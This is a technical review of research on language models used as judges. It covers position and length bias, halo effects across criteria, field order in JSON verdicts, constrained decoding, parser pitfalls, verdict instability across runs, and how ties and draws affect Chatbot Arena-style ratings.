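| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.9 | 48.2 |
| Always the most common label | 23.0 | 22.9 |

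All five judges scored higher on relevance than on overall quality, but this doesn't show that relevance is easier to judge. Ties count for a third of macro-F1, and the judges returned far fewer of them than the annotators did. A judge that never correctly identifies a tie can't score above 66.7. Ties are much rarer for overall quality, so missing a handful lowers the score a lot. The gap also nearly disappears in English, where the five judges average 44.1 on relevance and 43.1 on overall quality.

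None of the twelve judges is current. Most date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may well score higher. The comparison between criteria is more likely to hold for newer models than the scores are, because every judge rated the same pairs on each criterion.

That comparison shows different weaknesses on the two criteria:

| Measure | Relevance | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Human ties | 42.7% | 13.8% |
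| Position score | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Same verdict after an order swap | 61.9% | 70.3% |
| Extra preference for the longer answer, compared with people | +1.4 points | +3.2 points |
| Extra preference for answers from a related model | +4.1 points | +5.7 points |

The position score counts +1 when a judge picks the answer shown first, −1 when it picks the second and 0 for a tie, and averages over both orders. A judge that ignores order scores 0. Relevance had the strongest position bias of the five criteria. Ties can explain at most part of this, because naturalness has nearly as many human ties (38.4%) and the weakest position bias (+0.06). Some bias would be expected when two answers are equally relevant and the judge is reluctant to return a tie, since little except the order distinguishes them.

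Position bias also varied widely between judges. Across all criteria, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 were within 0.01 of zero, while the small Qwen2.5-7B scored +0.48. A developer with a strong judge may have little position bias to correct, but checking only overall quality could understate the bias in relevance verdicts, so those need their own check.

Length had the opposite pattern. The judges' excess preference for longer answers was smallest on relevance and larger on overall quality. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges favoured the longer one on overall quality 9.1 points more often than people did. When the lengths differed by less than a quarter, this gap between judges and people disappeared. Longer answers often contain more, so length itself may not be the cause, but the result is one reason not to use overall quality as a stand-in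 for relevance.

### Five criteria in one call, or one call each

A developer who wants several verdicts can request them together or in separate calls. Separate calls have an obvious attraction: the judge cannot carry an earlier verdict over to the next criterion if it never sees it. Mikhailov and colleagues ran every judge both ways, with and without a rationale of one or two sentences before the verdict. The mean macro-F1 over all judges, criteria and languages was:

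| | One call for all criteria | One call per criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 38.3 | 38.1 |
| Rationales, then verdicts | 39.6 | 36.6 |

Separating the criteria lowered the average score by 3.0 points with rationales, but by only 0.2 points without them. With rationales, scores fell for all twelve judges and in all seven languages, although the drop in Yoruba was small enough to be chance. The overall drop was still 2.3 points among the seven judges that most reliably returned a readable verdict, so malformed output doesn't explain it.

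The small benefit from rationales in joint calls is less convincing. The seven reliable judges showed no benefit, and the gain came largely from the three weakest judges, which returned more readable verdicts when they also had to write rationales.

It is unclear why rationales hurt in separate calls. Judges wrote about twice as much per criterion in those calls, averaging 65 tokens against 33 in joint calls, and a judge that writes at length about a single property may find a difference where the annotator saw none. Consistent with this, adding rationales to separate calls lowered the scores for truthfulness, safety and relevance, the three criteria with the most human ties, by 1.3 to 4.6 points, and left naturalness and overall quality almost unchanged. But five criteria are too few to settle the question. Mikhailov and colleagues also collected only one completion per judge in each condition,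 used one prompt per language, and chose that prompt on the same pairs they then reported.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on nine human-labelled datasets, both one criterion at a time and on whole rubrics. Both modes led to the same conclusions about how well a cheap classifier can replace these judges and how similar their errors are.

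### Coherent reasons for wrong verdicts

Developers can't identify bad verdicts by checking whether the judge's rationale supports them. Mikhailov and colleagues gave annotators 390 of the judges' rationales, in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without the instructions or the answers, and asked them to work out which answer each rationale favoured. The annotators recovered the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales when the verdict was wrong and 85% when it was correct.

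The content of the rationales was a little more informative. In the joint calls, rationales for correct verdicts had a coverage score of 36 in an automatic comparison with the human justifications for the same pair, while rationales for wrong verdicts scored 21. But this check requires a human justification, and anyone who has one also has the label.

Some of the "wrong" verdicts are also debatable. In one pair, both answers list the unique selling points of an online survey tool. The annotator preferred A overall because it was richer and more detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose B because A confused the general benefits of online software with points that set this tool apart from its competitors. The objection is serious because the request was for unique selling points, and a second annotator might have agreed with it. The dispute resembles the one over the 1929 essays, except that here the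 judge argued for relevance and the annotator favoured the fuller answer.

The five leading judges agreed with each other more than with the annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.46 compared with 0.28). When one judge was wrong, another was wrong on 69% of the same comparisons, against a general error rate of 38%. All five gave the same verdict and the annotator a different one on 10.4% of the relevance judgments and 12.8% of those on overall quality. Across the five criteria, the judges preferred one answer where the annotator saw a tie in 57% of these unanimous errors.

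Each pair has only one human label, so some of these cases are probably mistakes or unusual opinions by the person labelling. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also found that judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels on criteria with graded levels, even in sets where several people had rated each item. Extra judges add little. A majority vote of the five leading judges scored 48.9, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro alone at 49.4.

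### Measuring halo in essay marks

Agreement with human labels doesn't show why a verdict is wrong. A judge might get relevance wrong because it misread the request, or because good writing influenced its verdict. The second problem is the halo effect, in which an impression on one criterion tends to affect the scores on the others. Researchers have documented it in human examiners for a century.

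Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, applied the examiners' methods to twelve judges, mainly Claude, Llama and Amazon Nova models. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. The main material was 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, the Brazilian school-leaving exam. Each judge marked five competencies from 0 to 200 in a single call, without explanations, and did this three times per essay.

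The plain correlation between two competencies is a poor measure of halo. A student who argues well probably also writes clear sentences, so even a perfect examiner would give correlated marks. Sunkavalli therefore used a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It predicts each mark from the general standard of the essay, the severity of the judge, the difficulty of the competency and the repeat run:

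log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ_essay − α_judge − δ_competency − ρ_run − τ_k

Here P_k is the probability of a mark in category k, and τ_k is the difficulty of reaching that category from the one below. The residual is the difference between the actual mark and the prediction. Residual halo is the correlation between a judge's residuals on two competencies, averaged over all ten pairs.

Suppose the model predicts 120 for an essay on every competency. If the judge gives 160 five times, all the residuals are +40. If it gives 160, 80, 120, 160 and 80, the residuals are +40, −40, 0, +40 and −40. A judge has high residual halo if it tends to score an essay above the model's predictions on all competencies together, or below them on all together. The measure can't show that the judge is mistaken, because an essay may be better on every competency than the other raters thought.

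The judges' mean residual halo was 0.264, ranging from 0.15 for two Claude Sonnet versions to 0.49 for Nova 2 Lite. For comparison, Sunkavalli used trained human raters on two sets of American school essays from ASAP, a public essay-scoring competition. The raters' residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set, well below the judges' mean, and 0.26 on the other, about level with it. Sunkavalli had planned to compare the judges with the pooled human figure of 0.148. Their mean was 0.116 higher, just over the required margin of 0.10.

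### Why the comparison with people reversed

This comparison was flawed because the judges had marked Portuguese essays on five competencies, while the human raters had marked American essays in English on different traits. After seeing the result, and at a reviewer's suggestion, Sunkavalli had eleven of the judges mark the American essays on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted one model to all the marks for each set.

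| Comparison | Judges | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Judges on Brazilian essays, people on American essays | 0.15 to 0.49 | 0.00 to 0.07 (set 7); 0.26 (set 8) |
| Everyone on American set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Everyone on American set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge now exceeded the more halo-prone of the two human raters on either set. The judges' values had not fallen much, with medians of 0.19 on set 7 and 0.37 on set 8, on either side of the original mean. The human values had risen sharply, although the human marks were unchanged.

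Sunkavalli attributes the reversal to the measure's dependence on the essays, the rubric and the set of raters in the model. The way the model works suggests a more specific cause. With only the two human raters in the model, their marks determine the general standard of each essay, so the prediction already includes much of a rater's overall impression. When eleven judges are added, their marks largely determine that standard. A person who likes an essay more than the judges do will then mark it above the prediction on every trait, and the model counts this as halo.

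If that is right, the second comparison is unfair to the humans, whom the judges outnumber eleven to two. That comparison removes the evidence that judges have more halo than trained examiners, but it doesn't show that they have less. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved until someone repeats the matched comparison as a pre-registered test. Until then, halo values from different studies can't be compared.

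### What a separate call removes

Sunkavalli's test of separate calls is more useful to a developer because it compares each judge with itself. Six of the cheaper judges marked 125 of the Brazilian essays again, with one call per competency. Their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with improvement in five of the six. This experiment was exploratory, and the published figures average over all pairs of competencies, so they don't isolate relevance.

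The likely reason is that the judge no longer sees its earlier marks. Random variation is also independent between separate calls, which lowers the correlation without making any mark more accurate. Sunkavalli does not report whether the separate marks agreed better with the human ones. PRIMEAPE tested agreement and found that separate calls did not improve it on average, so reducing the halo effect may not improve the verdicts.

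Even in a separate call, a judge asked only about relevance still sees whether the writing is polished. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (NLG is natural language generation), demonstrated this problem on older judges by damaging one property of a text at a time. They took 1,000 good texts, mainly summaries and paraphrases, and had GPT-4 make 18 kinds of changes, such as adding spelling mistakes, swapping sentences or contradicting the source. Each change should have lowered the scores for certain criteria only. Forty annotators checked these expectations on a sample.

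The judges scored one named criterion at a time, but damage to one quality also lowered their scores for others. When a summary contradicted its source, GPT-3.5 lowered its score for non-contradiction by 3.68 points, but it also lowered its score for grammaticality by 2.78 points, although the grammar was fine. Spelling mistakes lowered the score for informativeness by 0.61 points, while deleting a sentence of information lowered it by only 0.11. GPT-4 was better at detecting the intended damage but worse at keeping unrelated scores unchanged.

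Hu and colleagues tried to fix this with more detailed definitions and an explicit instruction to rely only on the given criterion, but neither had much effect. They also had the judge list the relevant problems first or check its own evaluation afterwards, but the improvements were not generally significant. On LLMBar, however, GPT-4 improved considerably when the prompt stated that following the instruction came first. It may be easier to make a judge prioritise a property than ignore one, though the tasks are very different and both results come from models several generations old. They don't show that a current judge would take marks off grammar for a factual contradiction, but the method is still a good way to check.

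### Whether the criteria explain the overall verdict

Separate criteria would be most useful if they also explained the overall verdict. A developer could then see, for example, that A won because of its clarity despite being less relevant. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested whether criteria explain the verdict on Arena-Hard Auto, a set of 500 difficult user queries. Four judges compared answers with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, but not relevance, then gave an overall verdict in the same response.

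The researchers fitted a formula that predicts the overall score from the five criterion scores:

overall = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + … + β₅ × style + error

They also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, in case the judges combined criteria in a more complicated way. The share of variation that neither version could explain was 26% for GPT-4o mini and 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It was 52% for QwQ-32B with reasoning on and about 60% with it off. DeepSeek-R1-32B did worst, with 71% unexplained with reasoning on and 87% to 90% with it off.

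Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't follow their rubrics. They may be right, but the prompt also told the judges to consider how much each criterion should matter for the type of query. A judge that weighted correctness most heavily on a mathematics question and style most heavily on a poem would be following its instructions, yet a formula with the same weights for every query would leave part of its verdicts unexplained. The scoring program also recorded "no preference" whenever it couldn't read a verdict, which may also have added to the unexplained share. That share is therefore an upper limit on how far the judges departed from the rubric.

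Scores for most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, which Feuer and colleagues interpret as a failure to tell the criteria apart. Plain correlations can also be high because a better model probably gives answers that are both more correct and more complete, a problem that Sunkavalli's residuals address. Values this high are still suspicious for properties as different as safety and conciseness. Scoring each criterion alone changed the scores considerably but not the ranking of the models, so the ranking was not a result of scoring the criteria together.

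*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) also objects to Feuer and colleagues treating a low measure of how consistently a model's scores move together across questions as a sign that it is unfit to judge. The measure depends partly on which questions and answers are in the sample, so the same judge could pass on one set and fail on another. Only known correct labels, or tests with varied wording, can show how good the judge is.

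Developers therefore can't rely on criterion scores to explain the overall verdict. If a judge returns "B" for relevance and "A" for overall quality, style may have outweighed relevance, or the two verdicts may be largely unrelated.

### When the extra verdicts and calls pay

Separate criteria are worth requesting if someone will act on them individually. For example, a developer who wants to reject essays about the wrong crash needs a relevance verdict. In a joint call, the extra verdicts add only a few lines of output, and the evidence from PRIMEAPE suggests they are about as accurate as in separate calls. None of these experiments shows that adding criteria improves the overall verdict, so there is no reason to add them for that purpose alone.

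Separate calls need a stronger justification. They multiply the number of requests by the number of criteria, although *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that the cost rises by much less. They are most justified when the differences between scores matter, as in feedback that tells a student to work on structure and not on grammar. A halo effect would make those scores more alike, and Sunkavalli's result suggests that separate calls preserve more of the differences. With separate calls, the prompt should request the verdict without a rationale, unless the developer's own tests show that rationales help. If people need to read the reasons, a joint call is the better choice on present evidence.

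Those tests need pairs in which one answer is more relevant and the other is better overall. In a random sample of 200 ordinary pairs, only about 20 would have opposite human preferences on any two criteria, and fewer still would have them on relevance and overall quality. A developer can make more by pairing a plain answer to the request with a polished answer to a similar request, as in LLMBar. Separate calls are worth the extra expense if the relevance verdict favours the polished answer in the joint call but the plain one when the judge considers relevance alone.

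## Returning the verdict as JSON: field order, enforced schemas and parsing

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on everything written so far. A JSON object is no exception, so the order of its fields determines what a judge has to go on when it writes the verdict:

- Explanation first: P(e | x) × P(v | x, e)
- Verdict first: P(v | x) × P(e | x, v)

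Here x is the prompt with the texts to judge, e is the explanation and v is the verdict. In the second case the model chooses A, B or tie before writing any explanation, and then explains a choice it can't take back. A stated confidence that follows the verdict, like the 0.9 in the object for the 1929 essays, also describes a choice the model can't take back. Putting the confidence first wouldn't solve this, because the number would then refer to a verdict the model hasn't given yet.

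Field order can also mislead, because an explanation in the first field may justify a choice that the model had already more or less made. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that simple probes could read a model's final answer from its internal activations before it began its written reasoning, and that pushing the activations in the probe's direction changed the answer. Conversely, a model that works through the comparison in a hidden trace can draw on that trace for every field, even a verdict that comes first, so field order should matter less.

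### Asking for JSON, extracting it and enforcing it

A developer can ask for JSON in the prompt, as in the example for the 1929 essays, but the model may still add a sentence before the object, drop a bracket or invent a label. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) asked 37 models for four output formats on 15 harmless items and checked only the format. Most models above about 1.5 billion parameters could put a verdict in double brackets or include a valid JSON object somewhere in their answer. Few consistently returned only the object, and results were also uneven when the verdict had to come at the end of the text.

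The usual remedy is to have a program search the model's text for the object or the verdict, which means the program can affect the results. Gemini 1.5 Pro left out closing brackets and put stray spaces in field names, so Biskupski and Kleber made their parser more tolerant to keep the model in the study. A more serious problem is a parser that misreads the verdict. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the first run produced 190 verdicts of CORRECT and none of INCORRECT, because the parser looked for the word CORRECT first and INCORRECT contains it. A search for a capital A would similarly find one in "Answer B". The researchers caught the error because a perfect score was impossible for such a small model, and they recommend checking the verdict counts for impossible results before trusting any label.

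Enforcement works inside the model's generation step. A schema lists the permitted fields and values, and the software blocks every token that would violate it. This is called constrained decoding. The probabilities of the remaining tokens are divided by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1 again:

P_schema(token) = P(token) / Z for permitted tokens, and 0 for all others

Suppose that at the verdict field the judge gives A a probability of 0.45, B 0.35 and tie 0.05. The other 0.15 is on words like "Both", which would open a sentence that ends by preferring B. The schema permits only the three labels, so their probabilities are divided by their sum, Z = 0.85, and become 0.53, 0.41 and 0.06.

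If B is correct, enforcing the schema has raised its probability from 0.35 to 0.41. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that with the prompt and the reasoning fixed, enforcement can't lower the probability of the correct verdict, provided the schema permits that verdict. But their proof counts a correct verdict in the wrong format as wrong. If someone had read the sentences that the schema blocks and counted the verdicts in them, B would have received 0.50, more than it gets under the schema. And if the two answers being judged are equally good but the schema offers only A and B, it excludes the correct verdict, so the judge can't be right.

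Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, gives the clearest example of what enforcing a schema can fix in a judge. In a pilot with free-text verdicts, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's outputs were unreadable, compared with almost none of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Many of Gemini's outputs exceeded the 4,096-token limit, which cut off the verdict at the end. Enforcing a schema nearly eliminated the failures, even though the explanation still came before the verdict.

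Ayyagari attributes the unusually high 24% failure rate to repetitive loops, probably caused by the very small reasoning budget in that pilot. It is unclear why the schema helped so much, since a model can also loop inside a JSON string. Ayyagari still recommends enforced schemas as standard practice for judge benchmarks, which is sensible because they add little overhead.

### One judging task, four output contracts

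*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* has the most detailed comparison of field orders. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a question, a response and one criterion, and varied the JSON object it had to return. The usual object had an explanation followed by a true-or-false verdict on whether the response met the criterion. A second version reversed the two fields, a third required the explanation field to be empty, and a fourth replaced the verdict with a score from 0 to 10.

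The judges were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which is small, and GPT-OSS-20B. Their verdicts served as rewards for training two other small models on about 17,000 medical or 16,000 scientific questions. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained models on two test sets per field. That makes eight results for each judge and contract, with these averages on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Contract | Judge: Qwen2.5-3B | Judge: GPT-OSS-20B |
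|---|---|---|
| Explanation, then verdict | 0.341 | 0.352 |
| Verdict only | 0.349 | 0.350 |
| Verdict, then explanation | 0.359 | 0.353 |
| Score from 0 to 10, then explanation | 0.344 | 0.363 |

Zhang and colleagues favour putting the verdict before the explanation, which was best or joint best among the three true-or-false contracts in 12 of 16 comparisons. On average, nearly all of the benefit came from the small judge, and the order made a negligible difference for GPT-OSS-20B. In a further test with a 7-billion-parameter model as both judge and trainee, verdict-first won three of four comparisons by a combined 0.014 but lost the fourth by 0.035, so it did worse on average despite winning more often.

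The researchers also checked the verdicts against the majority vote of three stronger models. Verdict-first was the most accurate true-or-false contract in five of eight settings. Compared with explanation-first, it correctly passed more of the criteria that a response met, but also wrongly passed more that the response didn't meet. Its explanations supported their verdicts more often in seven of eight settings, as expected when the model writes the explanation to fit the verdict. No human labelled any of these verdicts, and GPT-OSS-120B was both one of the three reference models and the final grader, so its quirks could affect both kinds of result.

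Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken explanation and then follow it. That would fit the LLMBar result, where GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four points when it had to write an explanation before its verdict.

The researchers compared the 0-to-10 contract with the explanation-first true-or-false contract, but their template for scores lists the score first, so the field order probably changed along with the scale. The verdict-first contract is a better match. Compared with that contract, scores still produced a better model after training in seven of eight cases with GPT-OSS-20B, but a worse one in all eight with Qwen2.5-3B.

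A likely reason for the gain is that scores distinguish between responses that would get the same true-or-false verdict. The training method, GRPO, samples eight responses to each question and learns from the differences in their rewards, so it learns nothing when all eight rewards are the same. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) similarly found that the scoring format accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in measures such as how often two candidates tie, while the choice of judge accounted for under 0.5%.

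A finer scale doesn't make the judgments more accurate. GPT-OSS-20B's measured accuracy was lower with scores than with true-or-false verdicts in all four of its settings, even though the measure gives partial credit only to scores. For example, a 7 counts as 90% right if the reference is 8. This partial credit also makes repeated scores look more stable than repeated verdicts, so the reported stability advantage of scores is hard to interpret.

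### No order wins everywhere

Other experiments give conflicting results on field order, sometimes for nearly the same task. AxBench's developers preferred an explanation before the score. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) adapted their prompts for a different judge, OLMo2-32B, which agreed more closely with human annotations when the score came first. Biskupski and Kleber found a verdict-first prompt slightly worse on average, especially for smaller models, the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' result for a small judge. In a fact-checking test in *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), putting the justification first raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 69.7% to 72.5% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 89.5% to 88.0%.

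Leaving out the explanation also has mixed effects. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges generally did worse without an explanation on an easy set of comparisons. On a hard set, weaker judges often did much worse, while a few of the best were unaffected or did slightly better. In PRIMEAPE, the effect of explanations depended on whether the judge assessed the criteria together or separately.

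These differences are mostly a few points, and their direction depends on the model and the task, so a developer has to try both orders on labelled examples. If both perform equally well, putting the verdict first is more practical, because a token limit can't cut it off and a developer who doesn't need the explanation can stop generation after the verdict. In the OLMo2 experiment, stopping there reduced the output from about 150 tokens per judgment to 10.

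It's worth checking the raw output to see that the model kept the fields in the chosen order. Most programs read JSON fields by name, so swapped fields cause no error.

### Whether the format harms the judgment

Field order explains part of the best-known objection to JSON. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that models reasoned worse under format restrictions than in free text. One of the largest drops was on a puzzle that requires joining the last letters of several words. In JSON mode, an API setting meant to guarantee valid JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every response, so it answered without first working through the puzzle.

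In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that the prompts had not been equivalent. One of the JSON prompts for the letter puzzle told the model to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON or naming any fields. In Kurt's own runs, Llama 3 8B scored about 66% on the puzzle in free text, 73% when a better prompt asked for JSON, and 77% when the software also enforced the schema. The four points from enforcement are only six answers out of 150, and Kurt works for a company that sells software for structured output. The choice of parser changed the score far more than the schema did. One set of the original study's recorded outputs scored 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with the language model that Tam and colleagues had used to extract answers, and 61% with a more flexible pattern.

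*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) later separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it, testing open models on mathematics, science and logic problems. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the software also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call recovered most of the loss. Hidden reasoning did too, though less reliably. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format.

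Nguyen and colleagues report that enforcement matches or improves accuracy when the prompt and expected format are the same. For example, when Qwen3-32B extracted final answers to the letter puzzle from a smaller model's reasoning, enforcement raised the score from 60.7% to 66.1%.

The small loss that Lee and colleagues measured doesn't contradict the proof. Their schema also covered the reasoning, which the proof holds fixed, and their scoring tried to recover answers from badly formatted output, whereas Nguyen and colleagues count such output as wrong. Enforcement looks better when researchers do less to recover the unenforced answers. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) also provides some evidence of harm. The accuracy of a model that had to review its own work under a schema fell from 50% to 38%, but the sample was small and the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold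 for statistical significance (p = 0.059).

Almost all this evidence comes from problems that need several steps of reasoning. Choosing between A, B and tie is closer to classification, where even Tam and colleagues found that JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better. The objection applies mainly when a judge has to work something out before deciding, such as whether a proof is valid. In that case, the judge should reason in a hidden trace or free text before it fills in the schema.

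### Identical runs, different verdicts

A valid verdict may still change when the developer runs the same prompt again. Ayyagari had four judges compare ten models' answers with a fixed baseline, ten times over, with the same model version, an enforced schema and the temperature (the setting for randomness) at zero. The flip rate is the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If a judge returns A in seven runs and B in three, 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, a flip rate of 47% for that comparison. Averaged over all comparisons, the rates were:

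| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

The averages combine many stable comparisons with a few unstable ones. On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of comparisons. In the other 12.5%, any given pair of runs disagreed about 40% of the time. These changes in verdict largely cancelled out over hundreds of prompts, and no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it.

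Ayyagari didn't isolate the cause, but suspects small numerical differences that depend on how the cloud provider groups requests. The required output format may contribute too. If the explanation comes first, variation in its wording can affect the verdict. Zhang and colleagues found that repeated runs agreed most when the judge returned only a verdict.

When a developer compares two prompts, the share of verdicts that change must exceed these rates to count as a difference. With a flip rate of 5%, about ten of 200 verdicts will change between two runs of the same prompt. If moving a field also changes ten verdicts, the new order may have had no effect.

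### Counting unreadable verdicts

The simplest way to handle unreadable outputs is to drop them, but this can reverse a comparison. Suppose a developer tries both field orders on 100 labelled pairs, and some explanations run into the token limit:

| | Explanation first | Verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| Readable verdicts | 80 | 100 |
| Correct verdicts | 68 | 78 |
| Accuracy, unreadable dropped | 85% | 78% |
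| Accuracy, unreadable counted as wrong | 68% | 78% |
| Accuracy on the 80 pairs readable in both | 85% | 87.5% |

Verdict-first does better on the pairs that both versions judged. Explanation-first seems better if the developer drops the failures, but only because the 20 missing pairs were hard. Long explanations are probably more common for close calls, so a token limit can easily remove the hardest cases.

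Failures vary with the conditions of an experiment. *AMEL* (2026) tests whether earlier messages in a conversation influence a judge. Of its 84,088 outputs, 7.09% were unreadable, and the rate differed significantly between the conditions it compared. Strong models also produce unreadable outputs: the rate was 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.05% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Biskupski and Kleber saw some models refuse to judge harmful content, and others answer "somewhat_similar" when the only options were similar and not similar. Dropping the refusals removes harmful content from one test, and dropping the "somewhat_similar" answers removes borderline pairs from the other.

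It is safer to report the number of failures and recalculate the result under the most extreme assumptions about the missing verdicts. In the invented example, explanation-first accuracy must lie between 68%, if all 20 missing verdicts would have been wrong, and 88%, if all would have been right. *AMEL* calculates such bounds for its main effect. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) recalculated each judge's error rate with the unreadable verdicts counted as positive, counted as negative or left out. The rate changed by less than two percentage points for five of the seven judges and by at most 6.1 points for the other two.

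Dropping outputs that fail to parse is reasonable when the failures are rare and evenly spread. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) dropped them after finding that each judge had failures in fewer than 3% of its outputs, with a similar mix of failures on original and altered inputs. Ayyagari set a stricter rule, which was to abort the experiment if more than 1% of a run's verdicts were unreadable.

How to score an unreadable verdict in a deployed system depends on what the system does next. If it has no fallback, the verdict should count as wrong. If it retries, the developer should measure the accuracy of the whole procedure, including retries. Recording a tie is the worst option, because the failure then looks like a judgment that the answers are equally good.

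Developers still need to look at the outputs when they enforce a schema. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) describes judges that returned valid JSON with nothing in it, at rates that varied with the model, the language and the prompt. A parser accepts such an object, so the developer has to count empty fields separately.

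## What a tie means: draws in Chatbot Arena and ties from judges

A tie can be recorded for reasons other than an unreadable output. Suppose a judge compares two essays about the 1929 crash. It may return a tie because they are equally good, because they are equally bad, or because it can't tell which is better. The developer's program may also record a tie that the judge never returned, because the judge chose essay A in one order and essay B when the order was swapped.

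How to act on a tie depends on its cause. If both essays are good, the developer can use the cheaper model, and if both are bad, neither model is good enough. If the judge can't tell which essay is better, a stronger judge or a person might be able to. If the verdict reverses when the essays are swapped, the tie mainly shows that the order influenced the judge.

Reference labels have the same ambiguity. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) compares judges with human scores for the ASAP 2.0 essays. In 28.2% of the pairs, the two essays have equal scores. The scores are whole numbers, so a tie only shows that any difference was too small for the scale to register. Judges were less consistent on close pairs. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, had a consistency of 0.62 on tied pairs and 0.84 on pairs at least two points apart.

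### Ties from an order swap

Under Zheng and colleagues' rule, a win that doesn't survive an order swap becomes a tie. In 2023 they used this rule on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. The judges' agreement with people depended heavily on whether ties counted:

| Who is compared | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Comparisons left without ties |
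|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts, MT-Bench | 66% | 85% | 64% |
| Two experts, MT-Bench | 63% | 81% | 66% |
| GPT-4 and users, Arena | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 and users, Arena | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude and users, Arena | 53% | 84% | 48% |

The MT-Bench rows are for the first part of each question. Random verdicts would agree 33% of the time with ties and 50% without.

The well-known result that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time therefore covers only about two-thirds of the comparisons, those where neither side had a tie. Agreement about ties was poor. Based on the rounded percentages for MT-Bench, GPT-4 and the expert both had a tie in only about a third of the cases where at least one of them did. For two experts, the figure was roughly 27%.

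Leaving out ties also hides differences between judges. GPT-4's lead over the other two judges on Arena votes is ten or eleven points with ties included, because it reached a firm verdict more often, but only three or four points without them.

If a tie is recorded because a judge's verdict changed when the two answers were swapped, it is weak evidence that the answers are equally good. GPT-4's verdicts changed even on some LLMBar pairs, all of which have a correct verdict. This rule also records a tie both when the judge returns A and then B and when it returns A and then a tie, although the second result favours A. A developer who stores both verdicts can still tell these cases apart.

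### What a draw shows about the models

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied about 160,000 comparisons from three Arena datasets and found that users declared a draw in 30% to 40% of the comparisons in each. They questioned how leaderboard makers interpret these votes.

Rating systems borrowed from games treat a draw as evidence that two players are about equally strong. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, model A's expected score against model B is

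E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A) / 400))

where r is a model's rating. After the battle, A's rating changes by K × (y − E_A). Here y is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the changes. If A is rated 1,100 and B 1,000, E_A is 0.64. With K at 32, a draw costs A 4.5 points, which go to B. But if the user only asked for the capital of France, both models would almost certainly get it right, and the draw would be no reason to move their ratings closer together.

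Tang and colleagues left draws out of the rating updates to test whether including them helps. They went through the battles in order and predicted each result, draws included, from the ratings at that point. They predicted a draw when the two expected scores were close enough.

Leaving out draws raised average accuracy for all four rating systems tested, by 3.0% for Elo and by 0.5% to 1.1% for the others. These are relative gains. On one dataset, for example, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Leaving out the same number of battles at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from fewer updates. The researchers also kept the closeness threshold that worked best with draws included, which if anything favoured the standard method.

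They then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 queries from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. If other queries end in a draw 35% of the time, the easiest do so about 48% of the time. Other scores made no significant difference, except that the most subjective queries had fewer draws. The gap between the competing models' ratings hardly mattered. Even in the tenth of battles with the widest gaps, draws were only 4% to 11% less likely.

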